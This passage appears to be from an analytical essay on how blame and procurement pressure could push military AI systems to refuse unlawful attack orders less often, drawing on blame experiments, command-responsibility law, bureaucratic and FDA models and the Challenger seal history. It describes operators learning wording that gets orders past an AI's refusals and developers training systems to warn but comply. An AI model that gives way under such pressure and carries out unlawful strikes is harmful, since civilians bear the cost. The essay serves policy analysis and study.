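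Researchers disagree about whether people who blame a machine more blame the humans less. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative sample of the US public. When a mistake killed civilians, participants blamed the drone's operator less the more autonomous the drone was. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants in total, using stories that included military decisions. In the first two, people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether or not it was human. In the third, the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

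Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, found no such trade-off. In their first experiment, 145 people read about accidents in settings such as factories and hospitals. Calling the equipment an "autonomous robot" instead of a "machine" raised the blame it received by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. Blame for the human manager rose by 0.03, which could easily be chance. In their third experiment, about a military robot involved in a civilian's death, people blamed a more sophisticated robot more, but they blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation about as much either way.

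The two results may be compatible, because the studies asked about people in different jobs. Handing control to a machine leaves an operator less involved in what happens next, whereas someone whose job is to make the machine safe is, if anything, more involved. A commander has some of both roles, and it is hard to say which role the public would think of after an AI carried out an unlawful order.

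People also blame developers for harm. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which used a medical case, participants blamed an AI system's developer more when the patient died, though the effect was small. They also blamed the developer more when the system discriminated between patients. Both errors involved something the system did rather than something it declined to do.

Premise 2 therefore oversimplifies public opinion. People readily blame machines for harmful strikes and sometimes blame the humans less as a result.

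### Command responsibility and superior orders

The law treats the two errors much less evenly than the public does. A commander who orders a war crime is liable for it. Under command responsibility, commanders can also be criminally liable for knowingly failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, even if they never ordered them (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026, *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*).

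Wrongful compliance falls mainly under the first rule, because the commander gave the order. General Smith's case would fall under the second, if that rule applied to machines. Scharf and Bazzy cite the concern that the rule in the International Criminal Court's founding treaty assumes a human subordinate and so is hard to apply to an autonomous weapon.

A commander who did not know the facts that made an order unlawful is also hard to convict, because courts do not usually convict people of war crimes for honest mistakes. *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) argues that modern AI gives those who use autonomous weapons more opportunities to stay ignorant of the risks to civilians, because its behaviour is unpredictable and unintuitive. They may be able to stay ignorant even after an earlier strike has killed civilians.

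A system that can refuse would make it harder for a commander to plead ignorance. If it objects that the target looks like a school and the commander overrides the objection, the log will show that the commander was warned. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, distinguishes traceability, which means being able to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which means that a person has to answer for it. In his view, an audit trail supplies the evidence for holding a commander to account and doesn't absolve them.

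Scharf and Bazzy want courts to go much further and treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Developers, procurement officers and operators could then count as commanders and be criminally liable for war crimes that the AI helped cause. They also propose that anyone who knowingly relied on AI in a way that made unlawful outcomes more likely could be liable as an accessory. If courts accepted either proposal, the people who set the refusal threshold could go to prison for setting it too high. But these are only proposals, and for now a developer or procurer has little reason to fear prosecution for a strike that somebody else ordered.

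The rule on superior orders concerns the person who obeys. Under the Australian version, which Walker-Munro quotes in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, a member of the forces escapes conviction for obeying a lawful order, and also for obeying an unlawful one if they "did not know, and could not reasonably be expected to have known" that it was unlawful. So when a human subordinate carries out a plainly unlawful order, a prosecutor can charge both the person who gave it and the person who obeyed. If a machine carries it out, the prosecutor can charge only the person who gave the order.

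Often, though, a human operator will still carry out the commander's order to use a weapon, or will act on an AI's recommendation. Walker-Munro argues that these operators should learn how the system works and check its information against other sources, such as ground or satellite observation. An operator who didn't have time to check could more plausibly claim not to have known that the order was unlawful. As an armed force relies more on fast recommendations, a court may be able to convict fewer people when a recommendation is wrong.

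Nothing comparable happens after a wrongful refusal. A soldier who refuses a lawful order commits an offence, but a machine can't, and the commander whose order it refused has done nothing illegal. A procurer could perhaps claim that the developer broke its contract, if the contract said how often the system may refuse. Premise 2 is therefore roughly right about who faces which legal risks, but the commander's risk depends on whether a prosecutor can prove what the commander knew.

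### The operator as crumple zone, the machine as scapegoat

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish offers a different account of where blame goes. She argues that when an automated system fails, people place too much of the responsibility on its operator, who may have had little real control, and the system keeps its reputation. She calls the operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the passengers.

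In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found experimentally that observers blamed a person more for an AI's mistake when they knew the person could in theory have taken control.

This matters for refusals as well as strikes. Slavkovik and colleagues' definition requires somebody to have the power to override a wrongful refusal. A commander who has that power and lets the refusal stand is in the same position as a driver who never took the wheel, and others could reasonably ask why the commander didn't override it. Blame for the wrongful refusal would then fall partly on the commander, contrary to premise 2.

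Operators may also blame themselves. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), an analysis of civilian harm in human-AI military teams, warns that individuals may take the blame for acts they are not morally accountable for. It also warns that people whose role gave them little chance to prevent the harm may suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of feeling that they took part in something wrong.

Filler worries about the opposite problem, in which commanders use the machine to escape blame. He calls AI a potential "moral car wash", because layers of computation and confidence scores let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and not their own decision. The algorithm may then become a "synthetic scapegoat". Senior leaders can say they lacked the knowledge or control to prevent an error, which moves accountability down the hierarchy. Kneer and Christen discuss the philosopher John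 Danaher's related worry that manufacturers and users might exploit people's readiness to blame robots. The US public tends to blame operators less as autonomy rises, which suggests that this could work.

Both accounts can be true of the same strike, because the junior operator may take the blame that the general avoids. After the school strike at Minab, officials blamed the data and the reliance on AI, Palantir denied responsibility for both, and the US government did not publicly accept any responsibility.

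If commanders can avoid blame this easily, premise 2 overstates how much wrongful compliance harms them. Filler points to a rule that makes blame harder to avoid. US Navy regulations hold a captain responsible for the ship at all times, so a captain who is asleep during a negligent collision still loses command. A force could hold commanders responsible for their AI in the same way. The Navy can enforce its rule because collisions are impossible to hide, whereas many unlawful strikes are never established as errors.

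### Soldiers who refuse and soldiers who obey

Human soldiers face the same two errors, and they are often said to be punished sooner and more surely for disobedience than for obeying an unlawful order. This is plausible because the superior who gave the order notices a refusal immediately and has the power to punish it, but has an obvious reason not to report a subordinate who carried out an unlawful order. The legal pressure to obey is also greatest in combat. Walker-Munro explains that Australian law expects soldiers to use their "utmost exertions" to carry out orders in operations against the enemy.

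Nobody appears to have measured how often either error leads to punishment. Court-martial records would be a starting point for disobedience, but they would miss refusals that commanders dealt with informally. Measuring the rate for obedience would require knowing how many unlawful orders soldiers have carried out, and armed forces discover only some of them.

Individual cases fit the claim without proving it. The US lieutenant who refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 soon faced trial. By contrast, the public didn't learn for more than a year that US soldiers had killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968. In 1971 a court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley, who argued that he had followed his captain's orders. Another court martial acquitted the captain, and no other soldier was convicted over the massacre.

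The Pentagon announced that it would discipline nobody for the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021. Talbert and Wolfendale, two philosophers, argue that the US military's attitudes towards civilians are enough to make the institution and certain individuals blameworthy for such deaths. They call the failure of US leaders to take moral responsibility an ongoing injustice to the victims. But the Kabul strike rested on a misidentification, and nobody has established that a subordinate obeyed a plainly unlawful order. The case shows how mild the career consequences of a fatal mistake can be, but it is little evidence of how forces punish obedience.

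An officer can face harsher consequences for failing to shoot than for shooting wrongly. The US Navy treated the captain of the *Stark*, who did not fire on the missiles that hit his ship, more harshly than the captain of the *Vincennes*, who shot down an Iranian airliner.

A superior can't punish a machine for disobeying, but armed forces can complain to the company that trained it, ask for a version that refuses less, or buy from another company. Defence officials who dislike the restrictions on commercial AI models have already directed their complaints at the suppliers. For a developer that depends on military contracts, such a complaint is a commercial threat even if the refusal never becomes public and would never reach a court.

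## Which way blame pushes the refusal threshold

A defence official who dislikes an AI model's refusals can complain to the company that trained it, but the family of someone killed by mistake in an air strike rarely can. The prediction in premises 3 and 4 rests on this difference. The premises are that the people who set the refusal threshold respond to the blame and complaints that reach them, and that these weigh more heavily against refusal than against compliance. The direction of this pressure isn't obvious, because similar reasoning about drug regulators leads to the prediction that they will be too cautious.

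### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Suppose that a wrongful refusal costs *R*, a wrongful compliance costs *C*, and a correct decision costs nothing. The system estimates the probability that an order is unlawful at *p*. Carrying out the order then has an expected cost of *pC*, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. Refusing is cheaper when *pC* > (1 − *p*)*R*. Adding *pR* to both sides and dividing by *R* + *C* gives

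*p* > *R* / (*R* + *C*).

The right-hand side is the threshold that minimises expected loss. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful compliance is 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the system should refuse even an order it rates as 97% likely to be lawful. Conversely, anyone who sets the threshold at 90% is acting as if a wrongful refusal were nine times as bad as a wrongful compliance.

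A procurer who responds only to the costs that reach it will put different numbers into the formula.

| Costs that reach the procurer | *R* | *C* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in full | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| A tenth of the cost of wrongful compliance | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| A tenth of the cost of wrongful refusal | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a tenth of each cost reaches the procurer, the threshold stays at 2%, so a procurer who is equally badly informed about both errors has no reason to favour either. Premise 4 requires the procurer to feel a smaller share of *C* than of *R*.

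The difference between a 2% and a 17% threshold matters only if some orders fall between them. In the first example of 1,000 orders, none did, so both thresholds would refuse the same 100. A threshold of 0.2% would refuse all 1,000.

A tenth is an illustration, but a large discount on *C* is plausible. The US-led coalition accepted 24% of civilian-harm incidents in Iraq and Syria. If inquiries established the same share of errors, and the procurer suffered only for those, *C* would fall to 12 and the threshold would rise to about 8%. Scandal can have the opposite effect, because a strike as notorious as the one on the school at Minab may do the procurer so much political damage that it overestimates the harm from the next wrongful compliance.

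Commanders will also complain about correct refusals, and the formula leaves this out. If every refusal brings the procurer a penalty of 1 in complaints, whether or not the order was lawful, refusing is worthwhile for the procurer only when *pC* is greater than 1. With *C* at 5, the threshold rises only from 17% to 20%. But if so little of the harm from wrongful compliance reaches the procurer that *C* falls below 1, the procurer does best with a system that never refuses. The original formula can't produce that result, because *R*/(*R* + *C*) stays below 100% as long as wrongful compliance carries any penalty.

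### Officials who give in to avoid complaints

*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models what happens when complaints are the main check on a decision-maker. An official decides whether to grant a client a benefit, such as a medical procedure or a residence permit, which the client wants whether or not he qualifies. He complains if the official wrongly turns him down but keeps quiet if she wrongly approves him. Her superior can investigate a case, at a cost, and penalises her for any error that comes to light.

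Suppose the official's judgement is right 90% of the time, and she concludes that a client does not qualify. If she turns him down, there is a 10% chance that she is wrong, in which case he complains and the superior investigates. If she approves him, there is a 90% chance that she is wrong, but she gets into trouble only if the superior happens to check a case that nobody complained about. In general, she will turn him down only if

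(1 − *q*) × *r*₁ ≤ *q* × *r*₂,

where *q* is her accuracy, *r*₁ is the chance that the superior investigates a complaint and *r*₂ is the chance that the superior checks an approval without one.

If the superior investigates every complaint, they must also check at least 11% of approvals (*r*₂ ≥ 0.1/0.9) to keep the official from giving in. But only 10% of an honest official's approvals are mistaken, so most checks find no error. In the version of the model where the cost of checking rises with the square of the checking rate, a superior who simply weighed that cost against the errors found would check 10% of approvals. That is slightly too few, so the official gives in. In that version, the superior checks too few approvals at every level of accuracy below 100%.

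The superiors in Prendergast's model can foresee that officials will be tempted to give in. They do best by ignoring some valid complaints, checking more approvals than seems worthwhile, and giving officials longer to be sure of their decisions. An organisation that does all this turns down more clients than it would if officials were not tempted to give in. The model therefore predicts a pull towards saying yes that a well-run organisation may more than offset.

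Prendergast's evidence comes from the Los Angeles police, whose "clients" are suspects who would rather not be arrested. In 1998 the department began taking all complaints against officers seriously. It had previously fired or suspended fewer than 0.05% of its officers a year, but over the next few years it fired or suspended more than 10%. By 2001 narcotics arrests had fallen by roughly half, and officers had become less willing to confront suspects, for example by using force. The timing fits the model, but evidence from one department can't rule out other causes.

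The Los Angeles case supports premise 3, but the complaints in that case led to less force. They came from people the police had used force against. In a war, the targets of force can seldom complain to anyone who sets a threshold, while the people who want to use force can.

### Regulators who keep quiet the people who can embarrass them

The officials in Prendergast's model fear a penalty from their superior, while those in Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (a 2007 working paper, published as a journal article in 2009) want to protect their reputation. In Leaver's model, a regulator can be tough on an electricity company, by opening a review that could cut its prices, or generous, by leaving it alone. Toughness is right only if the company's costs have fallen. The company knows its costs, but the regulator has only an imperfect signal of them. Abler regulators get more accurate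 signals, and future employers or professional peers are trying to work out which regulators are able.

The company does best by announcing that it will "squawk", or publicise the regulator's mistake, whenever the regulator is wrongly tough, and say nothing when the regulator is wrongly generous. An able regulator can follow the evidence, since its tough decisions will usually prove right and show good judgement. A less able regulator's tough decisions would be exposed as mistakes more often, so if reputation matters enough, it is sometimes generous even when the evidence calls for toughness. Less able regulators can't always be generous, because toughness would then prove ability and they would want to be tough too.

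The bias disappears if the outside world learns about both kinds of mistake, or about neither.

Leaver tested the model on 99 American electric utilities in 39 states between 1982 and 1990. Under the model, state commissioners who serve longer terms should worry less about their next job and so open more reviews when costs are falling. If companies were bribing commissioners, longer terms should make commissioners more lenient, because the two sides would have more time to build trust. The data fit the first prediction. A term of six years instead of five was associated with a probability of review about 12 percentage points higher where costs had fallen most, but made no difference where costs had risen most. Longer terms were also associated with lower household electricity prices.

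The evidence has two weaknesses. The records often don't show whether the commission or the company asked for a review, and commissioners who serve longer may get better at the job. Leaver partly answers the second point by noting that the number of reviews dropped soon after states shortened commissioners' terms, before the commissioners could have lost any experience.

### Where the two models fit a military

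| | In Prendergast's model | In Leaver's model | With a military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wants a favourable decision** | Client | Regulated company | Commander |
| **Makes the decision** | Official | Regulator | Developer, through the system it trains |
| **Judges the decision-maker** | Superior | Future employers and peers | Procurer |

The developer takes the official's place because the system has no job or reputation to protect. Carrying out an order corresponds to granting the benefit. The commander can complain about a refusal, but has little reason to report that the system obeyed an order it should have refused. To keep a developer honest, the procurer would have to examine a sample of orders that the system carried out without objection, rather than wait for complaints. Prendergast's condition suggests how large the sample has to be.

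In Leaver's model, the temptation to favor compliance is greatest for developers whose systems are worst at telling lawful orders from unlawful ones. Those systems' refusals would most often prove mistaken, so their developers gain most when the systems comply. A developer with an accurate system might welcome a review of its refusals, since many of them would be found correct.

Both models fit military AI poorly in several ways. In each, the complainant knows the truth and complains only about real mistakes. Prendergast gets this result by assuming that an investigation always finds the right answer, so a client with a bad case gains nothing by complaining. Commanders will also complain about correct refusals, and an investigation may never show them they were wrong. Complaints would then carry less information than in either model, and a developer who responded to them would give up correct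 refusals along with mistaken ones.

A second difference is that the procurer may mainly want orders carried out, whereas Prendergast's superior wants each client to get what he deserves. *Consumers and Agency Problems* (2002) finds that complaints improve decisions when the complainant and the superior want similar things, and can make decisions worse when they don't. A procurer who mainly wants orders carried out wants what the commanders want, so it will find their complaints useful. The refusal threshold would still rise, but because the procurer wanted it to rather than because complaints had distorted its view.

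Unlike the officials in these models, the developer is also a company with a paying customer. Prendergast's *Bureaucratic Responses* (2016) argues that bureaucracies often treat clients in the opposite way from ordinary firms, even ignoring the most credible complaints, because many of their services have no price. A developer that sells to the armed forces has an ordinary firm's reason to listen to complaints, and a single change in training may alter how its system responds to thousands of later orders.

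Only one side can complain in Prendergast's model. He considers the model most relevant where the people who lose from a mistaken approval don't know about it or are too disorganised to object. Civilians under attack know they have been harmed but have no way to reach the procurer, as Airwars found after the US attack on Venezuela. Investigators, journalists and military lawyers sometimes raise the complaint instead, and Leaver expects the bias to shrink as more informed groups join in.

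Prendergast also allows for cases in which nobody should second-guess the client. Wrongly ignoring an emergency call can do so much harm that it may be best to send help even though some callers can't be trusted. A ship's captain ordering fire at an incoming missile is in a similar position to the caller. In the threshold formula, *R* is very large and the system should almost never refuse. A rising threshold in air defence may therefore be correct.

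### Why drug regulators may be too cautious

Drug regulation appears to contradict premise 4. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves or rejects companies' requests to sell drugs. If it approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified. If it delays a good one, patients die of a disease that the drug might have treated, but nobody can say exactly which of them it would have saved. Approval corresponds to carrying out an order and rejection to refusing one, so the evidence is lopsided in the same way as in premise 1. Yet the FDA's critics say that this imbalance makes it refuse too much.

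The criticism goes back to Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which examined a 1962 law requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The law also removed the FDA's 180-day review limit. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the earlier years and estimated that without the law, companies would have introduced about 41 a year after 1962. He concluded that patients lost far more from the missing effective drugs than they saved by not buying ineffective ones, and estimated the net loss as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

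Peltzman attributed the fall to the cost of complying with the law, and the article leaves drug safety aside. Later critics made the argument about blame. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official, on a supervisor who agreed that a drug was safe and effective but refused to sign the approval. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." According to *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, approving a harmful product can end a regulator's career, while withholding a good one is "usually a nonevent". In *The Invisible Graveyard*, Pandolfi quotes former FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt, who could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the FDA's failure to approve a drug, though committees had criticised approvals too often for him to count.

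This testimony comes from people who knew the agency, some of whom also wanted it to do less. It makes fear of blame a credible cause of caution, but it doesn't show how much of the caution comes from that fear rather than from a law that required the FDA to demand more proof.

*Protection without Capture*, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004), gives a fuller account of the pressures on the FDA. It describes a regulator that guards its reputation for protecting the public, which the FDA strengthened by keeping thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in Europe, off the American market. The regulator can't easily reverse an approval, and it can learn more by waiting, so some delay makes sense even if it has no fear of blame. A strike can't be reversed either, and a commander can often repeat a refused order with better evidence, so an AI has a similar reason to hold back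 when the target isn't about to disappear.

But Carpenter's regulator can also come under political pressure for delay, from companies that want to sell their drugs and from organised patients, such as people with AIDS, who want to take them. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports his view that deadlines for reviewing drugs draw in investors, financial analysts and patient groups, all ready to criticise the FDA. A deadline gives them a date on which to start complaining. An AI's refusal of an order likewise gives a commander a time, exact to the second, from which to complain.

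The two errors differ less in visibility than the FDA's critics suggest. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, discuss the painkiller Vioxx, which its manufacturer withdrew in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist blamed the drug for 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. Because heart attacks are common anyway, this figure is as much an estimate as any figure for the harm done by delay. The best-known example of harm from refusal is the late arrival in the United States of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. One researcher blamed the delay for more than 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting note that he used no rigorous statistical method and that, after nearly three decades, they knew of no study that had confirmed or refuted the figure.

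Carpenter's critics reply that a regulator can have a good reputation without making good decisions. The blog post *Regulator Status* argues that the FDA became admired for its scientific prestige and not for weighing harms and benefits well. The reply has some merit, but it doesn't refute Carpenter's account of the pressures on regulators. A regulator that wants to be admired will still respond to whoever can damage its standing, which depends on who is organised. The vaccine approvals of 2020 fit this account, since the whole public could see the harm done by waiting and approval came quickly. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the acceleration brought unprecedented net benefits.

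### What would have to be different in a military

Drug regulation and the Los Angeles police both support premise 3, since officials in each case seem to have moved towards whatever drew less criticism. Both cases also show that an error's visibility doesn't determine which way officials move. Blame can push a military AI towards compliance only if its procurer and developer have a different relationship with the people they disappoint than those officials had.

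| | Drug regulation | Attack orders in a war |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is turned down** | Companies that will need the regulator's approval again | Commanders in the force that pays for the system |
| **Who suffers from a wrongful approval or compliance** | Patients at home, who can vote, sue and write to Congress | Mostly foreigners near the target |
| **Who is blamed for it** | The regulator that gave permission | The commander who gave the order |

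The first row matters most. Cato Institute (2016) observes that drug companies hesitate to antagonise the FDA by complaining about delays, and also worry about alarming investors. The FDA has power over the companies it turns down, but a developer's system refuses orders from people whose organisation can cancel the developer's contract. Few people would expect a regulator to be too cautious if drug companies chose it and paid its salaries.

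The difference in the second row removes much of the pressure that makes the FDA fear approvals. Americans harmed by a drug have doctors, lawyers and representatives who can force a hearing. The victims of a mistaken strike abroad may have a local rescue group and perhaps a foreign journalist. Allies and international courts can embarrass a government, but blame from abroad usually arrives late.

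The third row is less certain, because commanders who expect to be blamed have reason to want a cautious system. They may want it more when thinking about orders in general than when giving one. If *R* is 1 and *C* is 50, a commander who thinks the present order has a 0.5% chance of being unlawful would put the expected loss at 0.25 for going ahead and almost 1 for refusing. A system that puts the chance at 10% would calculate 5 for going ahead and 0.9 for refusing. So the same commander can support a cautious system when a ministry is choosing one and be annoyed each time it refuses. The ministry only occasionally asks commanders how cautious the system should be, but it receives complaints about refusals all the time.

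Where these conditions don't hold, the drug pattern should return. If an armed force used such a system at home or among a close ally's civilians, its victims would have votes or influential governments. Free press coverage of a war should also bring the pattern back. Strong military lawyers could have a similar effect, as could an inspector general whose reports change budgets, provided that they review the orders the system carried out. Premise 4 therefore applies only to certain kinds of war and oversight. It became more plausible for the United States after the cuts to its civilian-protection staff.

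### The developer's two fears

The procurer and the developer face different consequences. A refusal that spoils an operation harms the procurer directly, because the operation belongs to its own side. The procurer also answers to ministers and legislators after an atrocity, though the officials who accepted the threshold may have moved to other posts by the time an inquiry reports. A defence ministry is likely to survive any single refusal or scandal.

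A developer can lose the contract, and if the public learns that its product helped to kill civilians, it could also lose customers, employees and investors who have nothing to do with defence. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. They objected to the company's association with drone warfare, although no atrocity had occurred.

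The balance between these fears depends on the company. Suppose each wrongful refusal adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a $200 million contract, so *R* is $200,000, and each wrongful compliance has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a scandal that names the developer. For a company with a large consumer business, the scandal might cost $1 billion, which makes *C* $10 million and the preferred threshold about 2%. A specialist defence company with few other customers might lose only $50 million, which makes *C* $500,000 and the preferred threshold about 29%. These figures are invented, but real specialist defence companies should also prefer a higher threshold than companies with large consumer businesses.

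If a procurer hears mostly about refusals, it will tend to prefer the specialist, and the refusal threshold in service will rise from 2% to 29% without any developer changing its product. The consumer company's caution affects the outcome only if its system is so much better than its rivals' that the procurer will tolerate the refusals. Leaving the market in protest doesn't help either. Project Maven continued after Google withdrew, and Palantir now supplies its main software.

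Secrecy weakens the developer's second fear, that of a scandal. A company faces a scandal only if someone can show that its system was involved, and even the US military can't always tell whether it used AI in a particular strike. If secrecy cut the chance of a scandal from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the consumer company's preferred threshold would rise from 2% to about 17%.

A developer that fears both outcomes may train the system to warn the commander and then carry out the order if the commander insists, which is close to what Grimal and Pollard call passive refusal. The commander has little to complain about, and the developer can cite the logged warning in its defence if the strike proves unlawful. The developer could keep the warning threshold at 2% with a system that never finally refuses an order. At that setting, most warnings would concern lawful orders, and commanders who had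 dismissed dozens of warnings would have little reason to read the next one carefully.

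## How small adjustments can become the normal setting

Under Premise 5, pressure for fewer refusals would raise the refusal threshold in small steps, rather than through one large change ordered openly by a defence ministry. People would come to treat each new setting as normal, and nobody would decide on the total change. NASA moved one of its safety limits in much this way between 1981 and 1986, and it left a written record of most of the steps.

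### Burned seals on the space shuttle

Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings, but it burned one on the second flight. An appendix to the report lists the damage flight by flight, along with the words officials used to describe it in reviews before later launches.

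| Flight | Deepest burn in a primary ring | How later reviews treated it |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | 0.053 inches | Not mentioned before the next flight |
| 10th, February 1984 | 0.040 inches | "Acceptable" |
| 12th, August 1984 | 0.046 inches | "Allowable" |
| 15th, January 1985 | 0.038 inches, with gas leaking past the ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| 17th, April 1985 | 0.171 inches, with damage to the backup ring | "Closed" |
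| 20th, August 1985 | 0.064 inches | "Within experience base" |
| 23rd, November 1985 | 0.039 inches | "No 61-B flight anomalies" (61-B was the flight's code) |

NASA recovered the boosters from eight of the first nine flights, and on one of those eight, gas had burned or leaked past a ring. The same thing happened on at least 11 of the next 15 flights.

In March 1984 Thiokol argued that the damage was acceptable because it had calculated that a burn could be at most 0.090 inches deep, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed at three times the motor's pressure in a laboratory test. That left a margin of about 5%. The burn of April 1985 was nearly twice as deep as the calculated maximum.

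Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, responded with a launch constraint, which formally barred further flights until engineers had solved the problem or explained why it wouldn't recur. He then waived the constraint before each of the next six flights. He and his colleagues had concluded that the ring had never sealed, and that the leak test before launch had used too little pressure to reveal this. So NASA raised the pressure, although it and Thiokol knew that higher pressure could blow holes in the putty protecting the rings. Damage occurred in the nozzle joint on 12% of flights tested at the original pressure and 88% of those tested at the highest.

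Warnings also got shorter as they moved up the organisation. In February 1985 Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis for a lower-level review, mentioning that cold weather made leaks more likely. The account that reached NASA headquarters was one page long and left out temperature. On 28 January 1986 NASA launched Challenger with its joints at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight. A joint failed and all seven people on board died.

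Reviewers came to accept a wider range of damage, first a burned primary ring, then gas leaking past it, and finally a burned backup ring. The burns themselves did not get steadily deeper. The worst one in a joint between segments before the Challenger accident was on the second shuttle flight.

### A standard that moved without broken rules

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015; first published in 1996), describes a cycle that NASA went through again and again:

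1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as a burned ring.
2. They formally acknowledged it.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They formally accepted the risk.
5. NASA launched the next shuttle.

Each time, reviewers compared the new damage with what they had accepted in the previous round. They had reasons for each step, but nobody compared what they now accepted with the original expectation that gas would never reach the rings. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says this happened partly because NASA's repeated fixes seemed to work, since the shuttle kept coming back.

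Vaughan had expected to find people breaking rules, but Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her recalling that the apparent violations turned out to be "completely in accordance with NASA rules". A waiver was an ordinary NASA procedure with its own paperwork, though members of the commission had treated the waivers as reckless. Vaughan also rejected the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette, because engineers had analysed the risk before accepting it.

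Feynman, who sat on the commission, objected that NASA treated each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. He and Vaughan can both be right, because people can reason that way in good faith and with a calculation to support them. Good faith is harder to credit after April 1985, when the damage far exceeded what the calculation allowed. Some insiders never accepted NASA's reasoning. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in July 1985 that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew.

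An auditor who checks a military AI only for broken rules may find nothing wrong, even if the system has become much more willing to carry out unlawful orders. Suppose a developer approves each new version as long as it carries out at most 5% more unlawful test orders than the version before. If ten versions in a row each reach that limit, the last will carry out 63% more unlawful test orders than the original, even though every version passed.

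The comparison with the shuttle has limits. NASA's engineers could recover the boosters and measure the burns, but an armed force may never learn that a strike was unlawful. NASA also stopped flights after one catastrophic failure, whereas a military AI could carry out many unlawful orders without any single strike forcing a halt. Even a halt may not end the habit. Vaughan's preface to the new edition describes a similar decision-making process before NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

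### How ordinary work moves toward the limit

At NASA, officials approved each new level of damage. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains how an organisation can approach its safety limit even if nobody approves anything. He pictures work as having three boundaries. Beyond one the business fails, beyond another the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary.

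People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. They keep the variations that save money or effort, so safety can decline without anyone wanting it to. His example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Different people, each trying to run their own part cheaply, had made decisions about its loading, timetable, docking and crew, and none of them could easily see the combined effect.

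The danger is greatest where several safeguards overlap, because breaching one has no visible effect as long as the others work. Suppose military lawyers catch 80% of unlawful orders, and the AI independently catches 80% of those the lawyers miss. Together they let through 4%. If complaints about delay reduce both rates to 60%, they let through 16%. Reducing each safeguard's effectiveness by a quarter has quadrupled the number of unlawful orders that get through. The people responsible for each safeguard might reasonably have thought that the other would catch what theirs missed, just as some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike.

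Rasmussen also warns that people tend to use up any extra margin of safety. If commanders know that a system screens for unlawful orders, they may check their own orders less carefully, and the system would then receive more unlawful ones. Safety campaigns can counter this tendency, but in his view they work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He is more hopeful about making the boundary visible to the people working near it.

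A simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the movement toward the boundary. This shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not how often real organisations behave this way.

Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, developed the related idea of "practical drift" from a military disaster. In April 1994 two American F-15 fighters over northern Iraq shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board, even though a US radar aircraft was controlling both flights. In his book *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributes the accident partly to practical drift, the slow separation of what people do from written procedures. He concludes that the people involved had behaved much as anyone would expect. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* describes the underlying problem as a mismatch between static rules that apply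 everywhere and tasks that vary from place to place. People find local workarounds, which then become the usual way of doing the job.

So NASA's official standard changed, while over Iraq practice moved away from a standard that stayed the same. A machine can't drift in Snook's sense by itself, because it applies the refusal behaviour its developer trained into it. But the people around it can drift, by learning which wording gets an order through, overriding refusals out of habit, or sending doubtful orders through another system. The force as a whole would then carry out more unlawful orders, even though the machine's threshold for refusing hadn't changed.

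### When a near-miss feels like a success

Each safe landing made the damage to the shuttle look less serious. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people generally react this way. They define a near-miss as an event in which chance helped prevent a failure.

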